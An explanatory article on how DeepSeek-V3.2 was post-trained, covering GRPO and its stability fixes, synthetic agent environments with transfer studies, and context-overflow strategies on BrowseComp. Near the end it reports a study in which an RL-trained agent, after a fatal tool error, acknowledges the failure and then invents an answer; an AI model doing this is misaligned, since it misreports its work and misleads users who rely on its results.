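DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for six domains: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding as an agent, and searching as an agent. It also covered writing and general question answering. All the specialists started from the same pre-trained version of V3.2, before any post-training. DeepSeek then trained each one with large-scale reinforcement learning in its own domain.

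The specialists' outputs became training data for the final model, which learned to reproduce them token by token. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning, or distillation when the examples come from another model. Every domain had examples for both thinking and non-thinking mode, and DeepSeek used different models to write the two kinds.

Training separate specialists lets engineers choose the rewards and settings for each domain without affecting the others. But a model trained to imitate the specialists can end up less skilled than they are. DeepSeek's researchers say the distilled models scored marginally below the specialists and that later reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. They don't publish the specialists' scores, so readers can't check either claim.

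### One mixed stage and its rewards

The final model then went through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning in a single stage that mixed reasoning problems, agent tasks and training on human preferences. A model trained on one domain after another can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the domains avoids this by training the model on all of them throughout. The researchers say this balanced performance well, but again they published no comparison.

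For reasoning and agent tasks, the reward has three parts. The main part depends on the outcome, which a program checks by fixed rules. The other two are a length penalty and a reward for language consistency, which presumably discourages switching between languages such as Chinese and English. DeepSeek doesn't publish the formulas or weights.

It did publish a length penalty for a later model, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, and V3.2's may have been similar:

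$$-\min\left(C,\; k\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

Here *ℓ* is the number of reasoning tokens, *L* is a reference length, *k* sets the strength of the penalty and *C* is the largest possible deduction. With invented values of *k* = 0.1, *L* = 10,000 and *C* = 0.3, the deduction is 0.2 for a trace of 20,000 tokens and 0.3 for any trace over 30,000. V4.1-Flash has an adjustable level of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek made *k* smaller at higher levels so that the model would learn to reason for longer.

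For general tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, a language model scores the response against a rubric, as it did for some of the search prompts. In the later *DeepSeek-V4*, the model being trained also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles. DeepSeek says this produces robust scores with only a small set of human annotations. A model that judges its own work may miss the mistakes it typically makes, which was also a risk with the agents that checked the search questions.

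DeepSeek states a budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, but it is unclear what that budget covers. One passage uses the figure for all post-training, and another uses it for reinforcement learning alone. It is also unclear whether the figure includes the specialists. If it does, the mixed stage accounts for only part of the budget. The researchers say that performance kept improving as they spent more on reinforcement learning, but they don't show scores at different budgets.

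### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

The training algorithm is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The difference is called the advantage:

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and two succeed and get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure has one of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The advantages add up to zero, since 2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

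The same advantage applies to every token in an attempt. If an agent makes thirty good searches and then misreads a date, training discourages the good searches along with the mistake. The method relies on good searches also appearing in successful attempts, so that over many groups training encourages them more than it discourages them.

The full objective, which training tries to maximize, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big[\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big]$$

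*G* is the number of attempts in the group, and *Lᵢ* is the number of tokens in attempt *i*. The ratio *r* is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It starts at about 1 and changes as training updates the model.

The clip limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. If *ε* = 0.2 and a token from a successful attempt originally had a probability of 10%, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 12%, a ratio of 1.2. For a token from a failed attempt with the same original probability, it stops rewarding decreases once the probability falls below 8%. The last term, weighted by *β*, penalizes moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training.

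Dividing by *Lᵢ* gives every attempt the same total weight, regardless of its length. Each token in a failed 40,000-token attempt therefore gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a failed 4,000-token attempt.

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. V3.2's version does not, which reduces the influence of very hard and very easy tasks. In a group of eight, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 1.75 with one success and 4 with four, so the harder task has 44% as much weight as the easier one. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise this to 66%.

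### Groups with no success

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The group then gives the model no information about how to solve the task. It also gives none if all eight succeed.

DeepSeek doesn't publish its group size. With an illustrative group of 16 attempts and a success rate of *p*, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)¹⁶:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with no success |
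|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |

At a 1% success rate, it takes nearly seven groups on average, or about 108 attempts, to get a group with at least one success. For an agent, each attempt may be a long conversation with many tool calls. Tasks that only just passed DeepSeek's pass@100 filter could therefore use a lot of computation for very little learning.

When only one of 16 attempts succeeds, that attempt has an advantage of +0.94, while each failure has −0.06. A rare pattern from the cold start could spread quickly this way.

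When every attempt in a group fails, the other parts of the reward can still change the model. Suppose the length penalty deducts 0.1 from four of eight failed attempts and 0.3 from the other four. The average reward is −0.2, so the shorter attempts have an advantage of +0.1 and the longer ones −0.1. The model then learns to give up sooner on a hard task. The V3.2 report does not say whether DeepSeek applied the length penalty to failed attempts.

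### Why long training runs become unstable

DeepSeek wanted to train for thousands of steps, but plain GRPO often breaks down in longer runs. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) tested it on search agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and training collapsed within 300 steps in all four variants.

One reason for instability is that the attempts don't come from exactly the model that training updates. To save time, DeepSeek generates a large batch of attempts and splits it into smaller batches for several updates. By the last update, the model has changed several times since it wrote those attempts. Researchers call the model's current behaviour its "policy", and data like this "off-policy".

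The software adds another difference, because DeepSeek generates attempts with programs built for speed and updates the model with other programs, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a system built to remove this difference. Training with VeXact remained stable across all the random seeds tested, and was more stable than with vLLM. The experiments used small models, but the result suggests that the mismatch alone can destabilize training.

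DeepSeek made four changes to GRPO to keep training stable. It published no training run with any of them switched off, so the effect of each change on V3.2 is unknown.

### Correcting the penalty for moving away from the reference model

The KL term in the objective measures how far the current model has moved from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Calculating it exactly would mean comparing the probabilities of every possible next token, so GRPO estimates it from the tokens the model wrote.

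The usual estimate goes wrong when a token has become much less likely than it was under the reference model. Write *π* for the token's probability under the current model, *π*ref for its probability under the reference model and *π*old for its probability when the model wrote it. The usual estimate pushes the token's probability back up with a strength of

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1.$$

If the reference model gives the token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 0.1%, the strength is 100 − 1 = 99. The strength grows without limit as the current model's probability approaches zero, so a few rare tokens can dominate an update.

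DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the ratio *π*/*π*old, which corrects for the fact that an older version of the model wrote the token. Working out the derivative gives a new strength of

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}.$$

If the token had a probability of 0.2% when the model wrote it, the strength is 0.5 × log 100, or about 2.3. With the correction, the strength shrinks towards zero as the token's probability does. The correction also removes a systematic error in the usual estimate's gradient, so the gradient is right on average.

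The mathematical argument is sound, but the researchers don't measure how much the correction helped. The correction matters less where the penalty is weak and has no effect where there is none. They found that training on mathematics, for example, can work better with a weak penalty or none.

### Ignoring failed attempts that are out of date

DeepSeek also leaves some failed attempts out of the main part of the objective. It drops an attempt if its advantage is negative and

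$$\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi} > \delta.$$

The left side is the average drop in the logarithm of the tokens' probabilities since the model wrote them. If every token in a failed attempt has become 10% less likely, the average is about 0.105, so DeepSeek would discard the attempt if the threshold *δ* were 0.1. DeepSeek has not published the actual threshold. Because *π*old comes directly from the software that generated the attempt, the test reflects both the model's updates and the difference between the generation and training programs.

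The researchers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that an attempt the current model has become unlikely to write can mislead it. The clip already stops training from lowering a token's probability further once it has fallen far enough. Dropping the whole attempt also stops training from lowering the probabilities of its other tokens. The researchers say this made training stable in some cases where it would otherwise have been unstable, but they do not describe those cases.

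Outside evidence supports dropping attempts that have drifted, but not DeepSeek's choice to drop only failures. In *CARM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on mathematics and tested it on three years of AIME problems. The model scored 70.4% when they kept every attempt, and 74.0% when they dropped both successes and failures whose average log-ratio had moved too far in either direction.

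A weakness of DeepSeek's average is that increases and decreases cancel out. If one token has become ten times more likely and another ten times less likely, the average is zero. Zhang and colleagues found that 195 of 1,024 real attempts passed a test based on this kind of average but failed one that ignored the direction of each change. The AIME score rose to 77.5% with the test that ignored direction.

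They then used this improved measure to compare dropping all drifted attempts with dropping only the failed ones. Dropping all of them gave 75.6% on AIME and 50.6% on a coding benchmark, while dropping only the failed ones gave 60.3% and 42.2%. The 60.3% is also below the 70.4% on AIME without any dropping, although the 70.4% comes from a separate set of runs.

This result doesn't show that DeepSeek's rule harmed V3.2, because DeepSeek's threshold may have removed far fewer attempts than Zhang and colleagues' method, which dropped about half of all attempts in the main runs. If a rule drops failures on that scale and keeps every success, the advantages no longer balance and the model learns mostly from its successes. The comparison is still a good reason for anyone copying DeepSeek's rule to test it against one that treats successes and failures alike.

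### Using the same experts

In V3.2's mixture of experts, a component called the router selects which blocks, or experts, process each token. When two experts have nearly equal scores, small numerical differences can change the selection, so the program that generates the attempt may use one expert and the training program the other. Training would then adjust an expert that wasn't used to generate the token, and the token's probability could change abruptly.

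DeepSeek records which experts the model used to write each token, then makes the training program use the same ones. The researchers call this crucial for the stability of mixture-of-experts models, but they don't show what happens without it. They say they have used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025.

DeepSeek still did this for V4.1-Flash, where the problem is more complicated because the model can be updated while a long attempt is still running. The attempt then continues under the newer version, and DeepSeek joins the recorded choices from each part instead of calculating them again. DeepSeek's long use of the method suggests that its engineers find it useful, though this is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

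### Using the same choice of tokens

When a model writes text, the software often excludes very unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling, it keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%. This prevents a long attempt from going wrong because of one unlikely token.

Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%. At a top-p of 90%, the software keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 67% and 33%. If the training program still includes all four tokens, it uses 60% and 30%, so the ratio *r* is 0.9 even though the model hasn't changed.

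A more serious problem is that the two excluded tokens never appear in any attempt. When an attempt fails, training lowers the probability of the tokens that appeared in it, and some of that probability moves to the excluded tokens. Successes have the opposite effect, but the two effects don't always cancel out.

DeepSeek stores the list of allowed tokens at each position and applies it during training. In the example, both programs then use probabilities of 67% and 33% for the two allowed tokens, and lowering the probability of one raises only that of the other. The researchers say that using top-p sampling with this list helped the model keep to one language. This makes sense if words from the wrong language are often among the unlikely tokens, but they give no figures.

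In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) tested this repair on a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model. When unlikely tokens were excluded, using the same list in training raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems by 8.8 percentage points after ten steps. When the model could choose any token, the repair made no difference, as expected. In tests on a smaller model, using the ratio *r* alone left 98% of the drift.

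V3.2 may have gained less than this. In the 9-billion-parameter experiment, every token in a group had equal weight. Long attempts fail more often, so failures contributed more tokens and the overall push was negative. Removing that imbalance alone gained 8.2 points, nearly as much as the full repair. V3.2's objective gives each attempt the same total weight, which removes most of this imbalance. Some drift remains because failed attempts tend to include more positions where the model is less certain and excluded tokens have more of the probability.

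Microsoft uses the same fix in its MAI-Thinking-1 model, according to *Stale but Stable* (2026). The paper's own experiments take a simpler approach and let the model choose from all tokens. That removes the mismatch, but the model may sometimes write the very unlikely tokens that top-p sampling is meant to prevent.

### How V4 replaced the mixed stage

For V4, DeepSeek still trained specialists with GRPO, using settings close to the earlier ones. But it replaced the mixed stage with on-policy distillation, which combines more than ten specialists into one model. The researchers say this avoids a performance loss that often occurs when mixed reinforcement learning combines skills, though they give no figures for it. In the V3.2 report, they had recommended the mixed stage for its balance across domains.

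In on-policy distillation, the new model (the student) writes its own attempt at a task. A specialist in that domain (the teacher) then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In V3.2's distillation, by contrast, the specialists wrote the text and the student learned to copy it. A student that only copies good examples gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, it learns what the teacher would do next after such a mistake.

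On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning usually gives one result for a whole attempt (Lu, 2025, *On-Policy Distillation*). This also helps with empty groups. If 16 attempts all fail, the outcomes give GRPO no training signal, but a teacher that can do the task still provides guidance throughout each attempt.

DeepSeek minimizes a weighted sum of the differences between the student and its teachers:

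$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher }i})$$

Many developers estimate each difference from the one token that the student wrote, which takes less computation. DeepSeek found that this made the updates noisy and often destabilized training, so it compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000. Storing these probabilities for every position and every teacher would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores the output of each teacher's last layer and calculates the probabilities from it when needed.

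The student can only learn what its teachers can do, so the specialists' training still largely determines how capable the final model can be. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek increased the number of teachers to more than 40. They can come from different stages of development and have different architectures, so DeepSeek can use its best model for each domain.

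## Whether the synthetic tasks are hard and whether the training transfers

DeepSeek's researchers asked whether their general tasks, such as the trip plan, are hard enough to train on, and whether training on them helps a model use tools it has never seen.

### The test on 50 tasks

To measure difficulty, they drew 50 general tasks at random and gave them to four models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the share of tasks solved within one, two and four attempts:

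| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 75% | 82% |

V3.2-Exp usually failed at the tasks it had built. This is probably because a model building a task could write a program that loops over every hotel and revise it until the verifier accepted the result, while a model solving the task has to call the tools itself and keep track of what they return.

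The scores are imprecise because there are only fifty tasks. With one attempt per task, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 6% to 24% for V3.2-Exp, 48% to 74% for GPT-5, and 38% to 64% for Gemini. GPT-5 is clearly better than V3.2-Exp at these tasks, but its interval overlaps with Gemini's, so the test can't reliably rank GPT-5 and Gemini.

The models must have made more than one attempt at each task, because 51% of 50 tasks is 25.5. The scores at four attempts all come to whole numbers of tasks (13, 31, 37 and 41), which suggests each model tried each task four times. Averaging over attempts removes some luck and makes the true ranges a little narrower, but the sample still contains only 50 of several thousand tasks.

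The tasks also vary a lot in difficulty. If V3.2-Exp had a 12% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it would solve 1 − 0.88⁴ = 40% of them within four attempts, but it solved 26%. The same calculation gives 98% for GPT-5, which solved 82%. Each model must therefore solve some tasks fairly reliably and others almost never.

GPT-5 failed nine of the 50 sampled tasks in all four attempts. Those tasks may be very hard, or their verifiers may reject correct answers. The verifiers accepted at least one of GPT-5's answers to each of the other 41, so at most 18% of the sample can be impossible, assuming those answers didn't exploit loopholes. The researchers don't say whether they drew the sample before or after removing the tasks that V3.2 never solved in 100 attempts.

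A task's difficulty also depends on how well a model works with the harness. Wang and colleagues tested models on the tasks in Agent World Model, an open system that resembles DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 36.1%, whereas DeepSeek had ranked GPT-5 above Claude. They suspect that GPT-5.1 sometimes did not follow the system prompt. On tasks that need eleven or more tool calls, Claude scored 31.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 3.0%.

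### Training on synthetic tasks alone

To test transfer, DeepSeek's researchers took V3.2's supervised checkpoint, from before the mixed stage of reinforcement learning, and trained it with reinforcement learning on only the synthetic general tasks. They used non-thinking mode to keep the effects of long reasoning out of the result.

DeepSeek tested the model on τ²-bench (which its report also calls Tau2Bench), where the model serves a simulated customer, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Both MCP benchmarks use tools from existing products and services, such as GitHub, Notion and web browsers.

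The model improved on all three benchmarks. The researchers plot the gains and call them substantial, but they don't state the scores in the text. They compared the model with V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning environments covered only search and code, and concluded that this narrower training did not help on the three benchmarks. If so, the general tasks matter far more than one would expect from their number, because search and code-repair tasks outnumber them 17 to 1 in V3.2's training.

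The comparison with the supervised checkpoint is fairly clean, since it shows the same model before and after one kind of training. The gains on the two MCP benchmarks are the most persuasive evidence of transfer, because DeepSeek's agent did not invent the tools used there. τ²-bench is closer in form to the training tasks, since its airline and retail problems also consist of function calls to a database under a set of rules, although they include a simulated customer, which the published trip task lacks.

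The comparison with V3.2-Exp is weaker evidence. That model had its own post-training, so it differs from the model trained on the synthetic tasks in more than its training environments. A fairer test would train the same supervised checkpoint on search and code for the same number of steps.

The synthetic tasks may also contribute more than the experiment shows. One of the specialist models that supplied examples for the supervised checkpoint was trained on general agent tasks, so the checkpoint may already have learned from this kind of data.

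DeepSeek's researchers describe a single run. They did not vary the number of environments or repeat the experiment in thinking mode, where the released model scores higher on all three benchmarks. Studies from 2026 address some of these gaps, mostly with much smaller models.

### Learning to use tools or learning the interface

Wang and colleagues ran the closest published counterpart. They trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on 526 of their synthetic environments, then tested them on benchmarks that had played no part in building the environments:

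| Model | BFCL (version 3) | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe, tasks solved of 179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 11 → 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 12 → 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 15 → 22 |

All nine scores rose. The gains on MCP-Universe were small in absolute terms, and the smallest model solved just one more task. On BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, most of the improvement came from easy problems. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the problems with the fewest tool calls and 1.1 points on those with the most.

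Other groups later tested the same 8-billion-parameter model, along with one trained on EnvScaler's environments. The figures from *EnvACE* (2026) follow from the score differences it reports:

| Who measured | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Trained on Agent World Model | Trained on EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, BFCL version 3 | 53.8 | 65.9 | 36.8 |
| *Agent-World*, BFCL version 4 | 40.4 | 40.0 | 47.6 |
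| *EnvACE*, BFCL version 4 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 47.1 |

In the two later evaluations, the gain from Agent World Model nearly disappears and EnvScaler's loss becomes a gain. The difference in benchmark versions can't fully explain this, because the results also conflict on "non-live" function calls, a category that both versions contain. Wang and colleagues measured 59.6% for the untrained model and 80.4% for their own, while the *Agent-World* researchers measured 90.2% for both models.

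The interface probably explains much of this. Wang and colleagues adapted the benchmarks so that a model reaches every function through two general tools, one that lists the functions and one that calls them. The untrained model seems to have handled this interface badly, and their training used a similar MCP interface. Much of the 12-point gain on BFCL may therefore come from learning the interface rather than from getting better at choosing which function to call.

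The gain on τ²-bench was reproduced more closely. *Agent-World* reports a rise from 26.2% to 34.4%, close to what Wang and colleagues had found. On MCP-Mark it reports 2.4% both before and after the training. The Agent-World and EnvACE teams have competing systems, so they had no reason to make this one look good, but their BFCL results agree.

Whether training transfers can depend on how much of a task's history the model is given. Wang and colleagues trained their models to work from only the most recent steps. When they gave the 4-billion-parameter model the full history instead, its score on τ²-bench fell from 22.6% to 9.4%, below the 15.8% it had scored before training.

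Practice with the interface is less likely to explain DeepSeek's result, because the supervised checkpoint had already learned DeepSeek's tool-call format from many examples and had less to gain from more practice. DeepSeek could have tested this by running both checkpoints in an unfamiliar harness.

### How many environments it takes

Training in a single environment improves performance little in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were a web shop, a search task, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world, which are more varied than a set of database tools. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 41 points on average in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others.

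Some of the transfer was harmful. After training in the grid world, the same model's score in the web shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers believe the model came to depend on the list. Training on the search task, however, raised the web shop score by 18.5 points, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request.

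More environments make this kind of dependence less likely. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on 10 environments made the 4-billion-parameter model much worse on the benchmarks, training on 100 made it better, and training on 526 improved it further.

*Agent-World* reports that the average score across four benchmark categories rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew to 1,978. Most of the gain came within the first 500 environments. The total gain overstates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the baseline is Qwen3-8B before any of the paper's training, and the trained model imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model before reinforcement learning began. Half of the average gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

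DeepSeek's 1,827 environments are well beyond the point where that curve flattens, although the curve for a model of V3.2's size could look different. The number of environments also isn't the only thing that matters. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes a system that builds its environments from online resources and outperforms its rivals while using far fewer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) identifies two properties that help training carry over to new environments: how much information the environment gives about its state and how much planning the tasks require. The trip task seems to require a lot of planning, at least.

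### Transfer to similar and less similar tests

Gains tend to be larger when the test resembles the training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* compared an agent trained on checked web environments with one trained on unchecked ones. The checks added 14.2 and 16.5 points on two benchmarks whose pages resemble the training environments, and 6.2 points on a third that resembles them less. The gains also suggest that faults in the environments reduce transfer.

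*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) also found smaller gains on problems less like the training problems. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on generated problems. On the study's own scale, the model gained 0.56 on new problems of the kinds used in training and 0.63 on unfamiliar optimization problems. The gain fell to 0.24 and 0.16 where the problems had a different decision structure or limited how much the model could explore. On ten categories of BFCL, which shares no tools with the training, the model gained 2.84 points.

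That model handled a task much longer than the generated problems, which matters for agents. It ran a simulated shop five times without going bankrupt, over 1,147 to 1,825 turns, while the generated problems took about 60 turns on average.

*EnvScaler*, by Song and colleagues, also reports uneven gains. After three Qwen3 models were trained on recorded examples from its synthetic environments, their scores rose by an average of 11.6 points on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, and 8.7 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The average gain was only 4.3 on Tau-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and the smallest model got slightly worse at the airline tasks. The training may not help with software work at all. *Agent-World* found that the 8-billion-parameter EnvScaler model did worse than the original Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench and Terminal Bench 1.0.

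In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model both writes the environments and learns from them. The model receives a reward for writing environments that it solves much better with a hint than without one, which favours problems just beyond its current ability. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent and 5.7 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

A more basic objection, raised in *ToolSpace* (2026), is that when a model designs tools around a made-up database, nothing guarantees that their logic matches any real interface. DeepSeek's trip-planning tools, for instance, return all the hotels in a city at once, whereas a real booking service might require dates and return the results in pages. *ToolSpace* instead takes its tools and the links between them from records of real tool use. DeepSeek's gains on the MCP benchmarks suggest that invented tools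 can still teach useful habits, but they don't show that invented tools teach as much as real ones would.

Evidence at V3.2's scale is scarce. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that was also trained across many environments, and reports that it generalizes strongly to unfamiliar real-world tasks. That result reflects the entire training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the environments contributed.

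### When the tools change

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the tools a model had trained with, whereas most benchmarks give a model new tools that work as described. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on simple map queries and calculations in a synthetic environment, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning, and then altered one thing at a time.

The model trained by reinforcement learning held up better against most changes than the imitation-trained model. When the researchers kept a familiar tool name but changed the description to forbid its use, the imitation-trained model often called the tool anyway, and the reinforcement-trained model did so less often. The reinforcement-trained model also followed instructions in error messages to switch tools, while the other tended to carry on as if the call had worked. This supports DeepSeek's choice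 to use the synthetic tasks for reinforcement learning and not only as examples to imitate.

Both models did badly when the researchers reversed which of two tools depended on the other. The documentation stated the new order, but the models often followed the one from training. A model could learn a similar habit from DeepSeek's tasks, such as always looking up a city before its hotels. However, training on so many different sets of tools should make any one fixed order less useful.

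Neither model reliably refused tasks that had become impossible. After a fatal tool error, the model trained by reinforcement learning usually acknowledged the failure and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards based on the assumption that every problem has a solution. DeepSeek's general tasks are based on the same assumption. The imitation-trained model refused 12.2% of the impossible tasks before training and almost none afterwards. When the researchers altered 30% of the training examples, including some that ended in a justified refusal, the rate rose to over 97%. They did not test an equivalent change to the rewards in reinforcement learning.

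## What to do when a task outgrows the context window

A question on the web search test BrowseComp can take hundreds of steps, and every page the agent opens uses part of its context window. In DeepSeek's tests, more than 20% of the questions took V3.2 past its limit of 128K tokens. An attempt that reaches the limit ends without an answer and scores zero.

V3.2 also fills its context window by repeatedly checking its own work. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, this made many attempts far too long, particularly on MCP-Mark's tasks with GitHub and with Playwright, a program for controlling a web browser. An agent that has just created an issue on GitHub might read it back, list all the issues to confirm it's there, and then open it again. DeepSeek's researchers say this habit lowered V3.2's scores, but they don't explain why the model does it. The training reward may have encouraged it, since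 an extra check sometimes keeps an attempt from failing and adds only a small length penalty.

### Three overflow strategies and parallel attempts

DeepSeek's researchers tested three strategies for continuing a task. The harness applies each one when the conversation reaches 80% of the context window, or about 102,000 tokens. For comparison, they ran several independent attempts at each question and took the answer from the one with the fewest steps.

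| Method | What the model reads next | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| No strategy | Everything so far, until the window is full | 51.4 |
| Summary | The question and a summary of the work so far | Up to 60.2 |
| Discard-75% | The question and the last quarter of the tool history | Plotted without a figure |
| Discard-all | The question | 67.6 |
| Parallel attempts | Each attempt has only its own history | Close to discard-all |

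If the tool history fills nearly all of the 102,000 tokens, discard-75% keeps about 26,000 and frees about 77,000. The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper doesn't say whether the 75% refers to calls or tokens.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes discard-all as resetting the context by removing all earlier tool calls, but other papers interpret this slightly differently. *AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the user's original prompt. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) also keeps a minimal description of the task. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the last tool result.

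With summaries, V3.2 took an average of 364 steps to reach 60.2, which the researchers call relatively inefficient. Discard-all scored 7.4 points higher. It roughly matched the parallel attempts with far fewer steps, probably because it starts again only when it has to. For example, if every attempt takes 100 steps and one question in five needs a second attempt, discard-all averages 120 steps per question, while four parallel attempts take 400.

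The 16.2-point gain from discard-all is surprisingly large. If 20% of the questions overflowed and nothing else changed, V3.2 would have had to solve 81% of them. It solved only about 64% of the questions that fit in the window, which should be the easier ones. Probably well over 20% overflowed, or the reset also corrected attempts that would have used 80% to 100% of the window and ended in a wrong answer.

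### Why starting again works

A BrowseComp question has a short answer and several clues. Once the model finds the right person or book, it can check the clues in a few steps without anything from its earlier attempts. Clearing the whole context therefore loses only the time it takes to search again.

Discarding earlier context can also remove a bad plan. *QuarkMedSearch* says that an overflowing context often means the agent chose a poor approach early on and kept adding useless searches to it. Xia and colleagues found that four large open models, not including V3.2, often gave up, or gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt, long before the window was full. They did this more often when the context contained more failed attempts.

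Telling the models to keep searching hardly helped. For Qwen3.5, the share of BrowseComp attempts that ended this way fell only from 53.4% to 53.0%. Discarding old tool results reduced it to 19.4%.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of finishing a task. If each attempt has a 30% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts finishes is 76%. In practice the attempts aren't fully independent, because the same model may repeat the same mistake each time.

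Feng and colleagues tested V3.2 on 200 BrowseComp questions, with a trigger at 40% of the window and a limit of 400 steps. They split the score into the chance of finishing and the chance that a finished answer is correct. On 73 questions, every strategy they tested reached the trigger:

| Strategy | Finished | Correct | Correct among finished | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard-all | 40 | 24 | 60% | 268 |
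| Keep the last five steps | 53 | 23 | 43% | 184 |
| Summary | 72 | 22 | 31% | 132 |

V3.2 reached an answer to nearly all of these hard questions when it used a summary, but most of those answers were wrong. With discard-all, it finished barely half the questions, but the answers it gave were right much more often. As a result, the two methods got nearly the same share of all the questions right.

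Over all 200 questions, however, discard-all scored 58.0% and summaries 48.5%, a difference of 19 questions. Only two of those 19 came from the 73 hard questions, and the other 17 came from questions that at least one strategy finished before the trigger. Those questions were probably easier, so a fresh attempt was likely to succeed. Luck may also have contributed, because the strategies are identical until the trigger.

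Summarizing took the fewest steps in Feng and colleagues' tests, whereas DeepSeek's runs with summaries averaged 364 steps. Feng and colleagues had a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, write the summaries. DeepSeek doesn't publish its summary prompt or name the model that wrote its summaries, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

### Summarizing and discarding in other tests

Two more papers compared the strategies on BrowseComp. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek's V4-Flash, and *When History Is Multimodal* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

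| Who measured | Model | Trigger, in tokens | No strategy | Summary | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | V3.2 | 102K | 51.4 | 60.2 | 67.6 |
| Feng and colleagues | V3.2 | 51K | 43.5 | 48.5 | 58.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | V4-Flash | 160K | 58.8 | 63.9 | 67.1 |
| Su and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64K | 59.8 | 71.7 | 71.3 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | 32K | 35.0 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
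| Xia and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | 32K | 33.8 | 49.0 | 46.0 |

Both strategies beat doing nothing in every row. Discarding does clearly better for the DeepSeek models, while summarizing does slightly better for the other three. The advantage of summarizing is at most three points on samples of 100 or 200 questions, so it could be due to chance.

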